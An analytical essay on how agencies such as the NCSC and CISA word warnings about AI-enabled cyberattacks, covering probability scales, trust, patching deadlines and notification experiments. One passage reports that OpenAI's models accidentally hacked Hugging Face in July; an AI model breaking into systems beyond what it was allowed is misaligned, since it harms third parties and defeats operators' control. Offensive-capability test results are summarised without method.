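A published scale helps only if readers know and use it. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey that Budescu and his colleagues ran in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the writers meant. In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the IPCC wrote "very likely", meaning over 90%, the vast majority took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

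Half of the participants could open the IPCC's table of definitions through a link. They did so about one time in eight, and 27% of their estimates matched the definitions. The others saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and 40% of their estimates matched.

That is an improvement, but most answers were wrong even with the correct range on the screen. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that some people's own views about climate change may have influenced their estimates. The IPCC's overlapping bands probably added to the errors, since it isn't obvious that "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%.

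Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit what people already think the words mean. Budescu and his colleagues built such a scale from American answers and tested it on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of estimates matched it, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own scale. The UK government says it chose its terms and ranges to fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

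But how the average reader understands these terms depends on the subject. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled results from medical studies, puts the average reading of "very likely" at 84%. That fits the American band for the term and the British band for "highly likely", but it is well above the 70% that people gave for climate. Individuals also differ, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. An agency can't assume that readers who have doubts about AI will read "highly likely" as 80–90%.

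In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the NCSC's situation, because they used sentences from American intelligence reports and the bands from Directive 203. They assigned 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, to four groups. One group saw only the words, one could click through to a table, one could see the range by hovering over the word, and one saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

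Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. If someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official band was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% for ranges in brackets. The table and the mouse-over text made little difference. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the mouse-over text, so the researchers added instructions for the main experiment.

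Some of the gain from brackets arises because a participant who sees "5–20%" can simply type those numbers back. The experiment shows that readers take in a range printed in the sentence and usually don't take in one printed elsewhere, but it can't show whether they use the range afterwards. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating Sender–Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, compared words, numbers and the two together, and also found that words alone did worst. For an agency that already has a yardstick, printing the range after each term is an obvious improvement that takes little effort.

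### Whether numbers improve decisions

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants manage road treatment through a simulated winter. Each day, participants chose whether to pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze. Under the cost–loss rule, they should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above about 17%. Participants who saw the probability of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions, and kept more trust in the forecast, than those who saw the temperature alone.

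In 2022 Ripberger and colleagues reviewed the research on probability in weather forecasts and concluded that most people can use probabilities that are presented carefully, and generally make better decisions with them. But people get plenty of practice with weather forecasts. Participants in the road experiment learned each day whether they had been right, whereas a finance director reading about AI attacks may wait years to find out. The evidence still counts against the common worry that ordinary readers can't understand percentages.

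Numbers matter most for low probabilities, because many protective measures are worth taking even when harm is improbable. The engineering firm in the earlier example should switch off its web systems when the chance of a break-in is above 4%. If an agency tells the firm that a break-in is "highly unlikely", it will probably relax, but on the yardstick that term means 10–20%, so the firm should switch them off at once.

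The yardstick also has only one term, "remote chance", for all probabilities up to 5%. In the earlier example, the bank's yearly chance of a serious break-in rose from 0.2% to 1.2% after the Zero Energy result. Both figures fall under that term, so an agency using only the yardstick could not tell the bank that its risk had risen sixfold. The agency could show the increase by writing "from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 80".

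### What admitting doubt does to trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five studies that varied the topic, the amount of uncertainty and how it was expressed. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust in the numbers fell slightly. Explicit verbal statements that a figure was uncertain caused most of this fall, while numerical ranges had little effect. Participants did not read vague terms such as "about" and "estimated" as signs of uncertainty, so an agency that relies on them has not really told readers that it has doubts.

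These studies dealt with facts that someone could in principle measure, such as a current statistic. Stating uncertainty may reduce trust more when the subject is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites an experiment on predicted COVID-19 deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. It also cites research in which stating uncertainty made a source seem more honest to most people but less honest to a small minority.

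A security agency that gives a range should expect to lose little trust, if any. It has to deal with the same readers after the next test result, and it will probably lose more trust if it issues a confident figure in December and withdraws it in March.

### Do numbers claim too much?

The UK government reasonably argues for expressing uncertainty in words, because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. For example, nobody has the data to calculate the chance of an AI attack on a water company.

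The yardstick already gives each word a range, so an analyst who writes "likely" is claiming a probability of 55–75%. Printing the range shows readers that claim without making it more precise. The objection about false precision is a good reason not to write "63%", but it doesn't justify leaving out the range.

Ranges only partly solve the problem of false precision. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident compared with what happens, and an overconfident analyst will also give too narrow a range. Writing "likely" instead would not make the analyst better informed, but it would not look like the result of a calculation, as a narrow range can.

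Readers also can't judge the quality of the evidence from a yardstick range. An analyst might write "likely (55–75%)" after studying hundreds of incidents or after reading two news reports. Budescu suggests letting analysts narrow the standard range when they know more, for example to "likely (65–75%)". Analysts who know less should also be free to widen it, even if it then covers several terms on the yardstick. They should also say how often they expect the true figure to fall outside the range.

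Readers also need a best estimate to make a decision. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a break-in at the engineering firm at 1–15%. The firm's threshold of 4% lies inside that range, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to switch off. If the chance is 1%, switching off loses the firm £15,000 on average. If it is 15%, switching off gains £55,000. With a best estimate of 6%, the average gain is £10,000, so the firm should switch off now. The range is still useful because it shows that better information could change the decision. The online shop's threshold of 30% is above the whole range, so the shop can stay open without a more precise estimate.

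### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers the next two years. It comes from a team in the professional community that maintains the yardstick. The NCSC's previous assessment, which covered the period to 2027, included the yardstick.

The best-known forecast for this period is in the annual review of 3 November. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. The NCSC also expects that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. On the yardstick, "highly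 likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%.

Headlines changed or omitted the ransomware probability as soon as the news spread. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, used "likely" in the headline, which is a full band lower on the yardstick. The Straits Times' headline was that the UK "must expect" an attack, which sounds almost certain. The NCSC's news release gave no probability in its headline, which described the UK as "facing" such attacks. A director who saw all three headlines could have come away with three different forecasts. Headline writers might have found "80–90%" harder to alter, although none of the experiments described here tracked how press coverage changes a probability.

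Even the original wording leaves the period unclear. "By 2028" could mean by the start of that year, which is 14 months after the review came out, or by the end of it, which is 26 months after. The news release gives two years, which is near the later date.

The forecast is also for the whole country, so the risk to any one operator is far lower. If 200 operators of critical infrastructure faced equal and independent risks, an 80–90% chance for the country would mean about a 1% chance for each operator over the two years, which is a "remote chance" on the yardstick.

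Readers also can't easily tell when the NCSC is using the yardstick and when it is writing ordinary English. In its annual review, the NCSC says AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change what attackers want. Most readers will find that reassuring, but on the yardstick it means a 25–35% chance that AI *will* do so, which would be alarming. A range in brackets would have shown which meaning the NCSC intended.

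### Rewriting the December phrase

The NCSC used less formal wording in its blog post of 1 December. KBY Technologies quotes the post as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise UK company networks. In KBY's paraphrase, this applied to "a proportion" of those networks, particularly those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more detailed NCSC standard used mainly for essential services.

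A reader can't tell several things from this wording:

- **The probability.** "Possible" isn't on the yardstick and fits anything above zero. "Likely" starts at 55%. Adding "perhaps" leaves a range from almost nothing to 75%.
- **The share of networks.** Both 1% and 90% are proportions.
- **The event.** "Could compromise" describes what a model is able to do. It leaves open whether anyone will try, and whether the model has its safeguards.
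- **The period.** The claim might concern December 2026 or the time when open-weight models catch up.
- **The quality of the evidence.** The phrase has no confidence rating.

Without a figure for the share of company networks at risk, readers also can't judge whether "perhaps likely" is the right probability. AI models had already reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, so it is close to certain that the latest models could compromise *some* company networks, and "perhaps likely" is far too weak for that claim. It may be too strong if the share is nine in ten.

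The NCSC is clearer elsewhere in the same post. It told readers not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. It also forecast that comparable ability will likely reach open-weight models during 2027. Observers will be able to check this forecast because it names an event and a period.

To rewrite the unclear phrase, the NCSC would have to decide which claim it wants to make. **All the estimates in the two versions below are invented for illustration.** If the claim is about what the models can do, the notice might read:

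> Suppose that in December 2026 attackers had GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, and tried once to break into each of 100 UK company networks that do not meet Cyber Essentials. We estimate that they would take control of about 40 if nobody responded to the attacks, but the true number could be from 15 to 70. We have low confidence in this estimate because AISI has tested the model on one simulated network and has not yet measured how often it gets in from outside.

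A manager deciding what to do this winter needs the chance of harm:

> We estimate that about 2 in every 100 UK companies that do not meet Cyber Essentials will suffer a serious AI-driven break-in between 1 December 2026 and 28 February 2027. The true number could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and our estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. We have low confidence in it because victims often report attacks late and cannot always tell whether the attacker used AI. We will replace this estimate on 1 March 2027, or within two days if an open-weight model solves Zero Energy.

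Both versions are much longer than the original phrase. An agency could put the best estimate, range and period in the opening line and the reasons on a linked page. The range should stay in the opening line because hardly anyone in Budescu's survey followed the link.

The two figures differ so much because few attackers have such a model yet, and most companies won't face one this winter. A newspaper could still report the 40 as a forecast of break-ins, so an agency that publishes both figures should give the 2 first.

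A 2% chance may also sound too small to bother with, but it covers only three months. If the risk stayed the same, the chance over three years would be about 22%, and it would be higher if the risk rose. Both figures describe the same risk, so the agency should pick the period that fits the decision. A manager deciding whether to put extra staff on duty needs the three-month figure. A board deciding whether to replace old equipment needs the three-year figure, with a wider range and a statement that nobody can forecast AI that far ahead with much confidence.

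## Telling organisations what to do, and whether they do it

An organisation that believes a warning still needs an instruction its staff can carry out. A usable instruction specifies who should act, on which systems and by when, what they should do if they can't, and how to tell when the job is finished.

Patching means installing the updates that fix software vulnerabilities. Telling organisations to "improve their patching" leaves open who should act, what exactly they should do, by when, what to do if they can't, and how to tell when they have finished. An invented instruction that includes these details is: "By 5 p.m. on Friday, whoever runs your remote-access system should install version 4.2 on every server. If you can't, disconnect the system from the internet until you can. You have finished when every server's status page shows 4.2."

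An agency can be that exact only about a known product with a known fix. When it writes about AI in general, it can't name the product or the person, but it can ask each organisation to name them.

### The December advice

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC gave technical teams three ranked priorities on 1 December. The first was internet-facing systems. The NCSC told teams to remove from the internet any system that didn't need to be there, and to move many of the rest behind a login or a corporate VPN (a private connection for staff). It told them to patch whatever stayed exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.

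The second priority was old equipment. If staff cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume that an attacker may already be inside. The third priority covered everything else, including passkeys (sign-in keys stored on a device, which replace passwords), tested backups, practice for incidents and the removal of unsupported software.

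The table checks the main requests, as KBY Technologies reports them, for the parts of a usable instruction.

| Request | Who and which systems | By when | If that is impossible | How to tell it is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce internet-facing systems | Technical teams; anything that does not need internet access | No date | Put the system behind a login or VPN | No test given |
| Retire what cannot be patched | Technical teams; exposed systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor | No date | Assume that it may be compromised | The system is gone |
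| Patch within hours | Technical teams; systems that stay exposed | Hours, with no stated starting point | No alternative given | No test given |
| Review old risk analyses | No named role; analyses from 2025 or earlier | No date | Not applicable | No test given |

The request to patch within hours is the only one with a time limit, and a team could read it in several ways. The hours might start when the fix is released, when the first attack is reported, or when someone at the firm reads the notice. If a fix comes out on a Friday evening, it's unclear whether the firm should pay someone to install it that night. The request also doesn't distinguish flaws that attackers are using from flaws that nobody has exploited.

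The NCSC's December target is also much stricter than the government's own certificate, Cyber Essentials, which gives firms 14 days to install important security updates. In May, Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) told businesses that this window was now a hard requirement. A firm that installs a fix on day 13 can keep its certificate while missing the December target by almost two weeks. The certificate could serve as the minimum and the target as the ambition, but the NCSC would have to explain that. Otherwise, I expect firms to budget for the certificate, because customers and insurers check it.

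The request about old equipment has a fallback, but "assume it may be compromised" describes a belief without specifying what a team should do. The team could, for instance, cut the machine off from the rest of the network and search it for signs of an intruder.

The advice on risk analyses would be easier to follow if it specified that organisations should find every risk they accepted because an attack needed rare skill or too much time, and decide again whether to accept it. A hospital's 2025 judgement that nobody would spend a week of skilled work on breaking in may no longer hold, although its estimate of the damage from a day without its records is probably as good as it was.

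The NCSC also asked whether teams know which of their systems are exposed to the internet, maintain them fast enough, can detect suspicious activity, and can isolate and recover them. A manager can answer yes to all four questions without checking anything. KBY Technologies turned the questions into tasks, suggesting that teams list every service the internet can reach, name an owner for each, mark those they can't patch within a day, and measure how long they take to install a supplier's fix after its release.

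With those additions, the advice to a medium-sized company might read as follows. **The dates and time limits are invented.**

> By 18 December, your head of IT should give the chief executive a list of every system that can be reached from the internet, with a named owner for each. The list is complete when an outside scan finds no system missing from it. By 15 January, disconnect the systems that nobody needs. On the rest, install each fix within 24 hours of its release if attackers are already using the flaw it repairs, and within 14 days otherwise. If you cannot meet a deadline, disconnect the system or limit it to staff who have logged in, and tell the chief executive which you chose.

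### The advice of April to June

In their open letter in April, ministers Kendall and Jarvis first addressed company boards. According to Rowe's *Ministers on AI threats*, they told boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting and regularly after that, and said it was "not an issue to delegate to your IT team and forget about". They directed larger businesses to the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice and smaller ones to an NCSC toolkit.

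The request for a board discussion is better in form than most of the December requests, because it specifies who should act and when, and the minutes show whether the discussion happened. But a discussion doesn't itself protect any system, so its value depends on whether the board releases money or accepts an interruption to a service.

The NCSC's "patch wave" post of 1 May gave more guidance on which fixes to make first. *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, in The Record, reports that the agency asked organisations to update internet-facing systems first and to automate updates where possible. It recommended automatic updates even for embedded devices (the small computers inside other equipment), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. Where automation wasn't possible, it suggested ranking flaws with SSVC, a short series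 of questions for deciding how urgently to act. According to Computer Weekly, it advised teams that couldn't update everything to start with outward-facing systems and then move to critical security systems. An overstretched team can fall back on this order, whereas the December request for patching within hours offered no fallback.

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 18 June, was more general. It recommended "frequent and timely patching", less exposure to the internet, better control of suppliers and an "assume compromised" mindset, all without deadlines. It did put one task in a useful order: list the systems, find out which ones the internet can reach, then decide whether each needs to be reachable. Between June and December, the advice on patching speed went from "timely" to "within hours", while the list of measures hardly changed.

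### The complaint that it is all basics

Many readers noticed that the December advice repeated earlier advice. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* told the security firm's customers that none of it was new but that the NCSC wanted it done faster. The NCSC agrees that it isn't new, but says these measures would have stopped nearly all the AI-driven attacks it saw this autumn. AI has made neglect more dangerous, because a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes", as Martin quotes the agency.

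Wider data support the emphasis on patching, and an agency's advice would be worse if it dropped patching in favour of something new. Verizon's 2026 report covered more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of them and with stolen login details in 13%.

But the NCSC's defence is based on attacks that used cheaper, weaker models, and Zero Energy gives a reason to doubt that this defence will remain valid for much longer. The Astra models took over a network that followed many recommended practices, although the models had extra access and there was no security team to stop them. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, so a company with night staff may still stop them. The basics are therefore the right advice for the clinics in the earlier example. The bank has probably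 done most of them already and would gain more from practising how to detect an intruder and isolate part of its network at night.

Following the same advice also takes more work than it used to. An organisation that had patched 95% of its systems was once fairly safe, since a human attacker might give up before finding the other 5%. Automated tools search exhaustively and cheaply, so organisations now have to patch every system, which is far more expensive. An agency that describes this as the usual advice hides the added expense from those who have to pay for it.

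None of this shows that repeating the advice changes what organisations do. Most of them had heard it many times before 2026.

### What owners did when researchers told them about a flaw

The best experiments on this question are several years old. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites, became public in April 2014. It exposed secrets held on the affected servers and was front-page news. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that patching levelled off after about two weeks. Nearly two months after the announcement, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular still had the flaw.

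Three weeks in, the researchers looked up contacts for networks that still had affected machines and randomly split the contacts into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May, so the second group served as a control for about a week. In that time, the patching rate was 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the second. The emails therefore raised the patching rate by almost 13 percentage points, or nearly half.

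The control group had also seen three weeks of headlines about the flaw. The email added that the recipient's own organisation had it, and on which machines. This makes the study unusually relevant to AI warnings, because it suggests that a specific notice can get organisations to act when a widely publicised general warning has not.

Heartbleed also shows that organisations may carry out only the first part of an instruction. Attackers could have copied the secret keys that prove a website's identity, so owners had to install the fix and then replace their certificates and keys. Among sites that still had the flaw 48 hours after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A clear test for completion might have caught that mistake.

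Two later experiments were less encouraging. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified thousands of network operators about three kinds of problem, including industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied the recipient and the amount of detail, and kept control groups that received nothing. The best method was to write directly to the network's listed contact and put the details in the message itself, which led an additional 11% of contacts to act, compared with the control group. Most contacts still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, and sending the message again didn't help.

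In the same year, *Hey, You Have a Problem* by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues examined where such messages fail, using more than 44,000 websites with known flaws. Of the 35,832 reports the researchers sent, only 2,064, or 5.8%, reached someone. About 40% of the owners who read a report then fixed the problem. Because so few owners read a report, the notified group did only slightly better than the control group, and 74.5% of the sites still had their flaws after a month.

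If 5.8% of reports reach a reader and 40% of readers act, about 23 reports in every 1,000 lead to a fix. A message that persuaded every reader would raise that to only 58, while reaching half of the owners with the original message would raise it to 200. The real gain would be smaller, because the flaws were gone from about a quarter of the sites within the month, and many of those sites' owners had never seen a report. Still, an agency with a good contact list and a mediocre message should do better than one with a good message and a poor contact list.

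A more recent trial had a much larger effect. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,754 websites with a privacy setting that could put their owners in breach of the law. Among notified owners, 56.6% corrected the setting, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The rate was 76.3% for letters from legal researchers that mentioned the law, and 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that mentioned only privacy. The correction was easy, and the messages linked to a tool that checked whether it had worked.

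In all four studies, the notices described a fault that the owners actually had. An AI capability warning can't do that, so 13 or 47 percentage points would be a very optimistic forecast of its effect. But most of the senders were researchers the owners had never heard of, and an organisation may take the NCSC more seriously. When an agency publishes general advice, it could also scan for exposed systems and write to their owners, which would provide some of the benefit of a specific notice.

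### CISA's ransomware pilot

In January 2023, the US agency CISA started its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot. CISA looks for internet-facing systems with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use, and its staff then contact the owners. It sent 1,754 notices in 2023. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then patched the system, protected it in another way or took it offline.

The pilot had no control group, so the 49% includes owners who would have acted anyway. In the Heartbleed experiment, nearly 27% of the control group patched within about a week. If the same share of CISA's recipients would have acted without a notice, the notices caused the action in about 22% of cases, or roughly 380. That figure is only an illustration, because the flaws and the periods differed, but it would still be a good result for a phone call or an email. About half of the owners had taken none of the three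 steps, even after a government agency told them that their system had a flaw criminals used.

### What deadlines add

CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies. In November 2021 it started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited, and required those agencies to fix each one by a set date, usually within two weeks for newer flaws. Everyone else could use the list as advice.

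Bitsight, which rates organisations' security from the outside, measured the results in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). The median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was listed and 621 days if it wasn't. Listed flaws tend to be more serious and better publicised, so this isn't a fair test of the list. Comparing organisations that face the same list is more informative. Federal agencies, which had to obey the deadlines, were 56% more likely than others to meet them. This is consistent with binding deadlines working better than advisory ones, though agencies also differ from companies in other ways. Overall, organisations fixed 60% of listed flaws late.

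On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this approach with one based on risk. In its notice of the new directive, CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer action on lower-risk ones. The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions, as Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* explains:

- Can the internet reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
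- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give full control of the system, or only partial control?

Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations, which Tenable calls a "16-tier remediation matrix". According to CyberScoop, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether an attacker has already used it. Less dangerous flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months. Agencies had 180 days from 10 June, until 7 December, to start meeting these deadlines.

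The directive contains nearly everything that the British December advice leaves out. It specifies the agencies, the systems and the number of days, and it lets some work wait. It also covers agencies that have severe difficulty installing a fix, which should contact CISA, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. The analysis calls the three-day deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a fix already exists.

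The three-day limit also can't apply until somebody has used a flaw in an attack, because a flaw joins the list only after that. In the PHP emergency, attackers tried the flaws four days before the fixes came out. A body that wants to act before attackers do would also have to act quickly on flaws that meet only the other three criteria, and accept that some of that haste will prove unnecessary.

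### How fast organisations patch now

Organisations take much longer than a few hours to patch. Clyde & Co report Verizon's median time for full patching as 43 days, up from the previous figure. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, so the 43-day median presumably covers only completed fixes, which would mean that a typical listed flaw stayed open for longer.

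The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* found in 2023 that 31% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, down from 43% in 2021. Businesses with such a policy may not follow it. The other 69% had not adopted even a 14-day deadline, so patching within hours would be a much bigger change for them.

These figures predate the first Mythos warnings in April 2026, so they provide a baseline for judging the warnings but don't measure their effect. They suggest that organisations were slow for reasons other than a lack of urgent warnings, since CISA's list is public and there is evidence that attackers have used every flaw on it.

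### When fixes arrive faster than staff can install them

This is partly because staff have more updates to install. Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The workload grows more slowly than the number of flaws fixed, because staff only have to install an update once per machine, even if it fixes 300 flaws. But suppliers also release updates more often, and staff have to test each one.

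The main argument against patching everything within hours is that updates need testing first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A hospital that installs every update at once lowers its risk of attack but raises its risk of breaking its own systems. It can reduce the second risk by updating a few machines first and waiting an hour or two before updating the rest, which still takes only hours if someone is on duty.

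Many organisations don't have someone to act on a warning. In the UK government, 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary staff, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. In March 2024 departments also lacked fully funded plans to repair 120 of their 228 legacy IT systems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* (2026) lists legacy systems and operational concerns among the causes of the delays that attackers count on.

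A simple queueing model with invented figures shows why a moderate rise in updates can overwhelm a team. Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and averages an hour to test and install each update, so it can handle 40 a week. If updates arrive at random times and take randomly varying amounts of work, the average time from arrival to installation is 1 / (1 − *a*) working hours, where *a* is the number of updates arriving per working hour. With 30 updates a week, *a* is 0.75 and the average is four working hours.

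| Updates a week | Average time if the team takes them in order | Average time for the most urgent tenth, if the team does those first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 working hours | 1.1 working hours |
| 38 | 20 working hours | 1.1 working hours |
| 60 | No stable average; the backlog grows by 20 a week | 1.2 working hours |

If the number of updates rises from 30 a week to 38, the average wait becomes five times as long, even though the team can still keep up. At 60 a week it falls behind, and after six months 520 updates are waiting. It can still install the most urgent tenth in little over an hour each if staff drop other work for them. Real updates tend to arrive in batches, which makes all of these waits longer.

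An overstretched team can therefore patch within hours only if the urgent group stays small. If suppliers and agencies marked 38 of the 60 updates as urgent, those 38 would take 20 hours on average, and the label would achieve very little. An agency that asks organisations to install every update within hours is in effect marking them all as urgent.

Ranking doesn't shrink the backlog either. If automatic updates handled half of the 60 updates in the example, the team's load would fall back to 30 a week. Retiring old systems also removes work permanently, whereas taking a system off the internet only makes its updates less urgent. That is a good reason for the NCSC to put exposure and old equipment first, and for funding both before the number of updates rises further.

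The agency can also do much of the ranking itself. Of CISA's four questions, three concern the flaw and have the same answer for everybody, or nearly so. Only the owner knows whether the internet can reach the affected system. If the NCSC published the first three answers with each alert, a small firm would have one question left to settle, and the advice could follow from it:

1. If attackers are using the flaw and the internet can reach your system, install the fix today or disconnect the system.
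2. If the internet can reach it and an attacker could automate an attack that takes full control, install the fix within three days, even if nobody has reported an attack yet.
3. For everything else, let automatic updates install the fix, or include it in your normal monthly round.
4. If no fix will ever come because the product is out of support, take the system off the internet now and give the board a price and a date for replacing it.

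The time limits are proposals, and a hospital may need longer for equipment that keeps patients alive. The fourth instruction depends most on people outside the technical team. The team can unplug an old server, but better advice would not have enabled the departments with 120 unfunded legacy systems to replace them without funding.

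## Who should issue the warning, and what should be held back

Recipients judge a warning partly by its sender. In the trial with website owners whose sites had a faulty privacy setting, letters from legal researchers worked more than twice as well as emails from computer scientists, although the letters also mentioned the law. A warning about AI can come from the company that built the model, a government institute that tested it, a security agency, a regulator or several governments together.

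| Issuer | What it knows best | How fast it can speak | Why readers may doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The model, its safeguards and its users | At once, even before release | It sells the model, and often the defence too |
| Government evaluator | How the model performs in a controlled test | Days or weeks after getting access | It relies on companies for access, and no test is a real network |
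| Security agency | Current attacks and common weaknesses | The same day, if it has prepared | It keeps secrets, and its parent body may spy on the same systems |
| Sector regulator | Which organisations matter most and which lag behind | Usually after the security agency | It may lack technical staff, and may want to avoid blame |
| Several states jointly | What all their agencies know | Weeks or months | The text contains only what everyone will sign |

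The Mythos warnings in spring show that some issuers act faster than others. The Australian Signals Directorate published a notice based on Anthropic's claims two days after the company's announcement. British ministers cited AISI's own test after eight days, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their statement after 76 days.

### What an independent test can settle

A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising it, so it was reasonable to ask in April whether Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do. AISI's test confirmed that the jump in ability was real, but because it used an undefended network, it could not show that Mythos would defeat a well-defended company. Researchers also reproduced many of Mythos's techniques with open-weight models, which weakened any claim that only Mythos could find the security flaws it found.

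The companies' open letter in August had a similar weakness, because its signatories sell both the models and tools for defending against them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced models. In July, OpenAI's models had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before the letter came out, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner. That admission is more believable than a forecast of more attacks, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from it.

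It is probably best to divide the work. The company would give the evaluator access and explain what its safeguards do, the evaluator would publish the result with its limits, and the security agency would turn it into advice. The regulator would then check whether organisations followed that advice, as Ofcom planned to do with the NCSC's advice. The company should warn the public directly only when it knows of a specific danger to its own users or when the agency fails to act.

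### When several sources warn at once

Warnings often come from several issuers at once. Weyrich describes a rainy day in November 2017 when four Swiss weather providers issued warnings for the area around Lake Lugano.

| Provider | Colour | Rain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MeteoSwiss, the national weather service | Yellow | Up to 70 mm in 24 hours |
| SRF Meteo, the public broadcaster's service | Yellow | 60–100 mm in 24 hours |
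| Meteonews, a private company | Orange | 60–90 mm in 48 hours |
| Meteocentrale, a private company | Purple | Over 100 mm in 24 hours |

About 50 mm fell. The providers disagreed about the rain, but they also used different warning scales. In the lowlands, Meteonews issues an orange wind warning from 65 km/h and MeteoSwiss from 90 km/h, so they could issue different colours for the same forecast.

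MeteoSwiss and the private companies also had different incentives. A MeteoSwiss warning can lead to expensive deployments of police, fire crews and soldiers, so the service keeps its share of false alarms below a set limit. Private companies don't have to do this, so they can warn more often. When Weyrich and his colleagues monitored the four providers from August to November 2017, at least one private company was usually giving a more severe warning than MeteoSwiss. AI companies and security agencies may differ in the same way, since an AI company that warns too often doesn't pay for the hospital overtime that results.

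To find out how people respond to such disagreement, the researchers surveyed 1,335 people in Switzerland in May 2018 and kept 1,195 responses. Participants imagined that it was Friday evening and they had spent months planning a birthday picnic by Lake Lugano that weekend. Two severe rain warnings then arrived almost together. The warnings either matched or differed in appearance (such as the colours), forecast, or both.

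People found matching warnings least confusing and pairs that differed in both appearance and forecast most confusing. They also rated inconsistent warnings as lower in quality and were less likely to say they would protect themselves. A difference in appearance alone was about as harmful as a difference in the forecast. Two agencies that agree on the facts could therefore still confuse readers by labelling the danger differently. But the experiment measured only intentions, and the later field study of wind warnings showed that results from imagined weather may not hold in real weather.

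An experiment by Losee and Joslyn, which Weyrich cites, partly conflicts with this. When successive forecasts of the same event were inconsistent, people trusted them less but were more likely to take precautions. People may take a changing forecast as a sign that the situation is changing, but take conflicting forecasts issued at the same time as a sign that somebody is wrong. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman also objects to making every source "speak with one voice", because it hides real disagreement among experts. Providers who reject the agreed message might stop warning altogether, so fewer people would hear a warning. Sandman offers no data for this, but the objection is serious when experts really do disagree.

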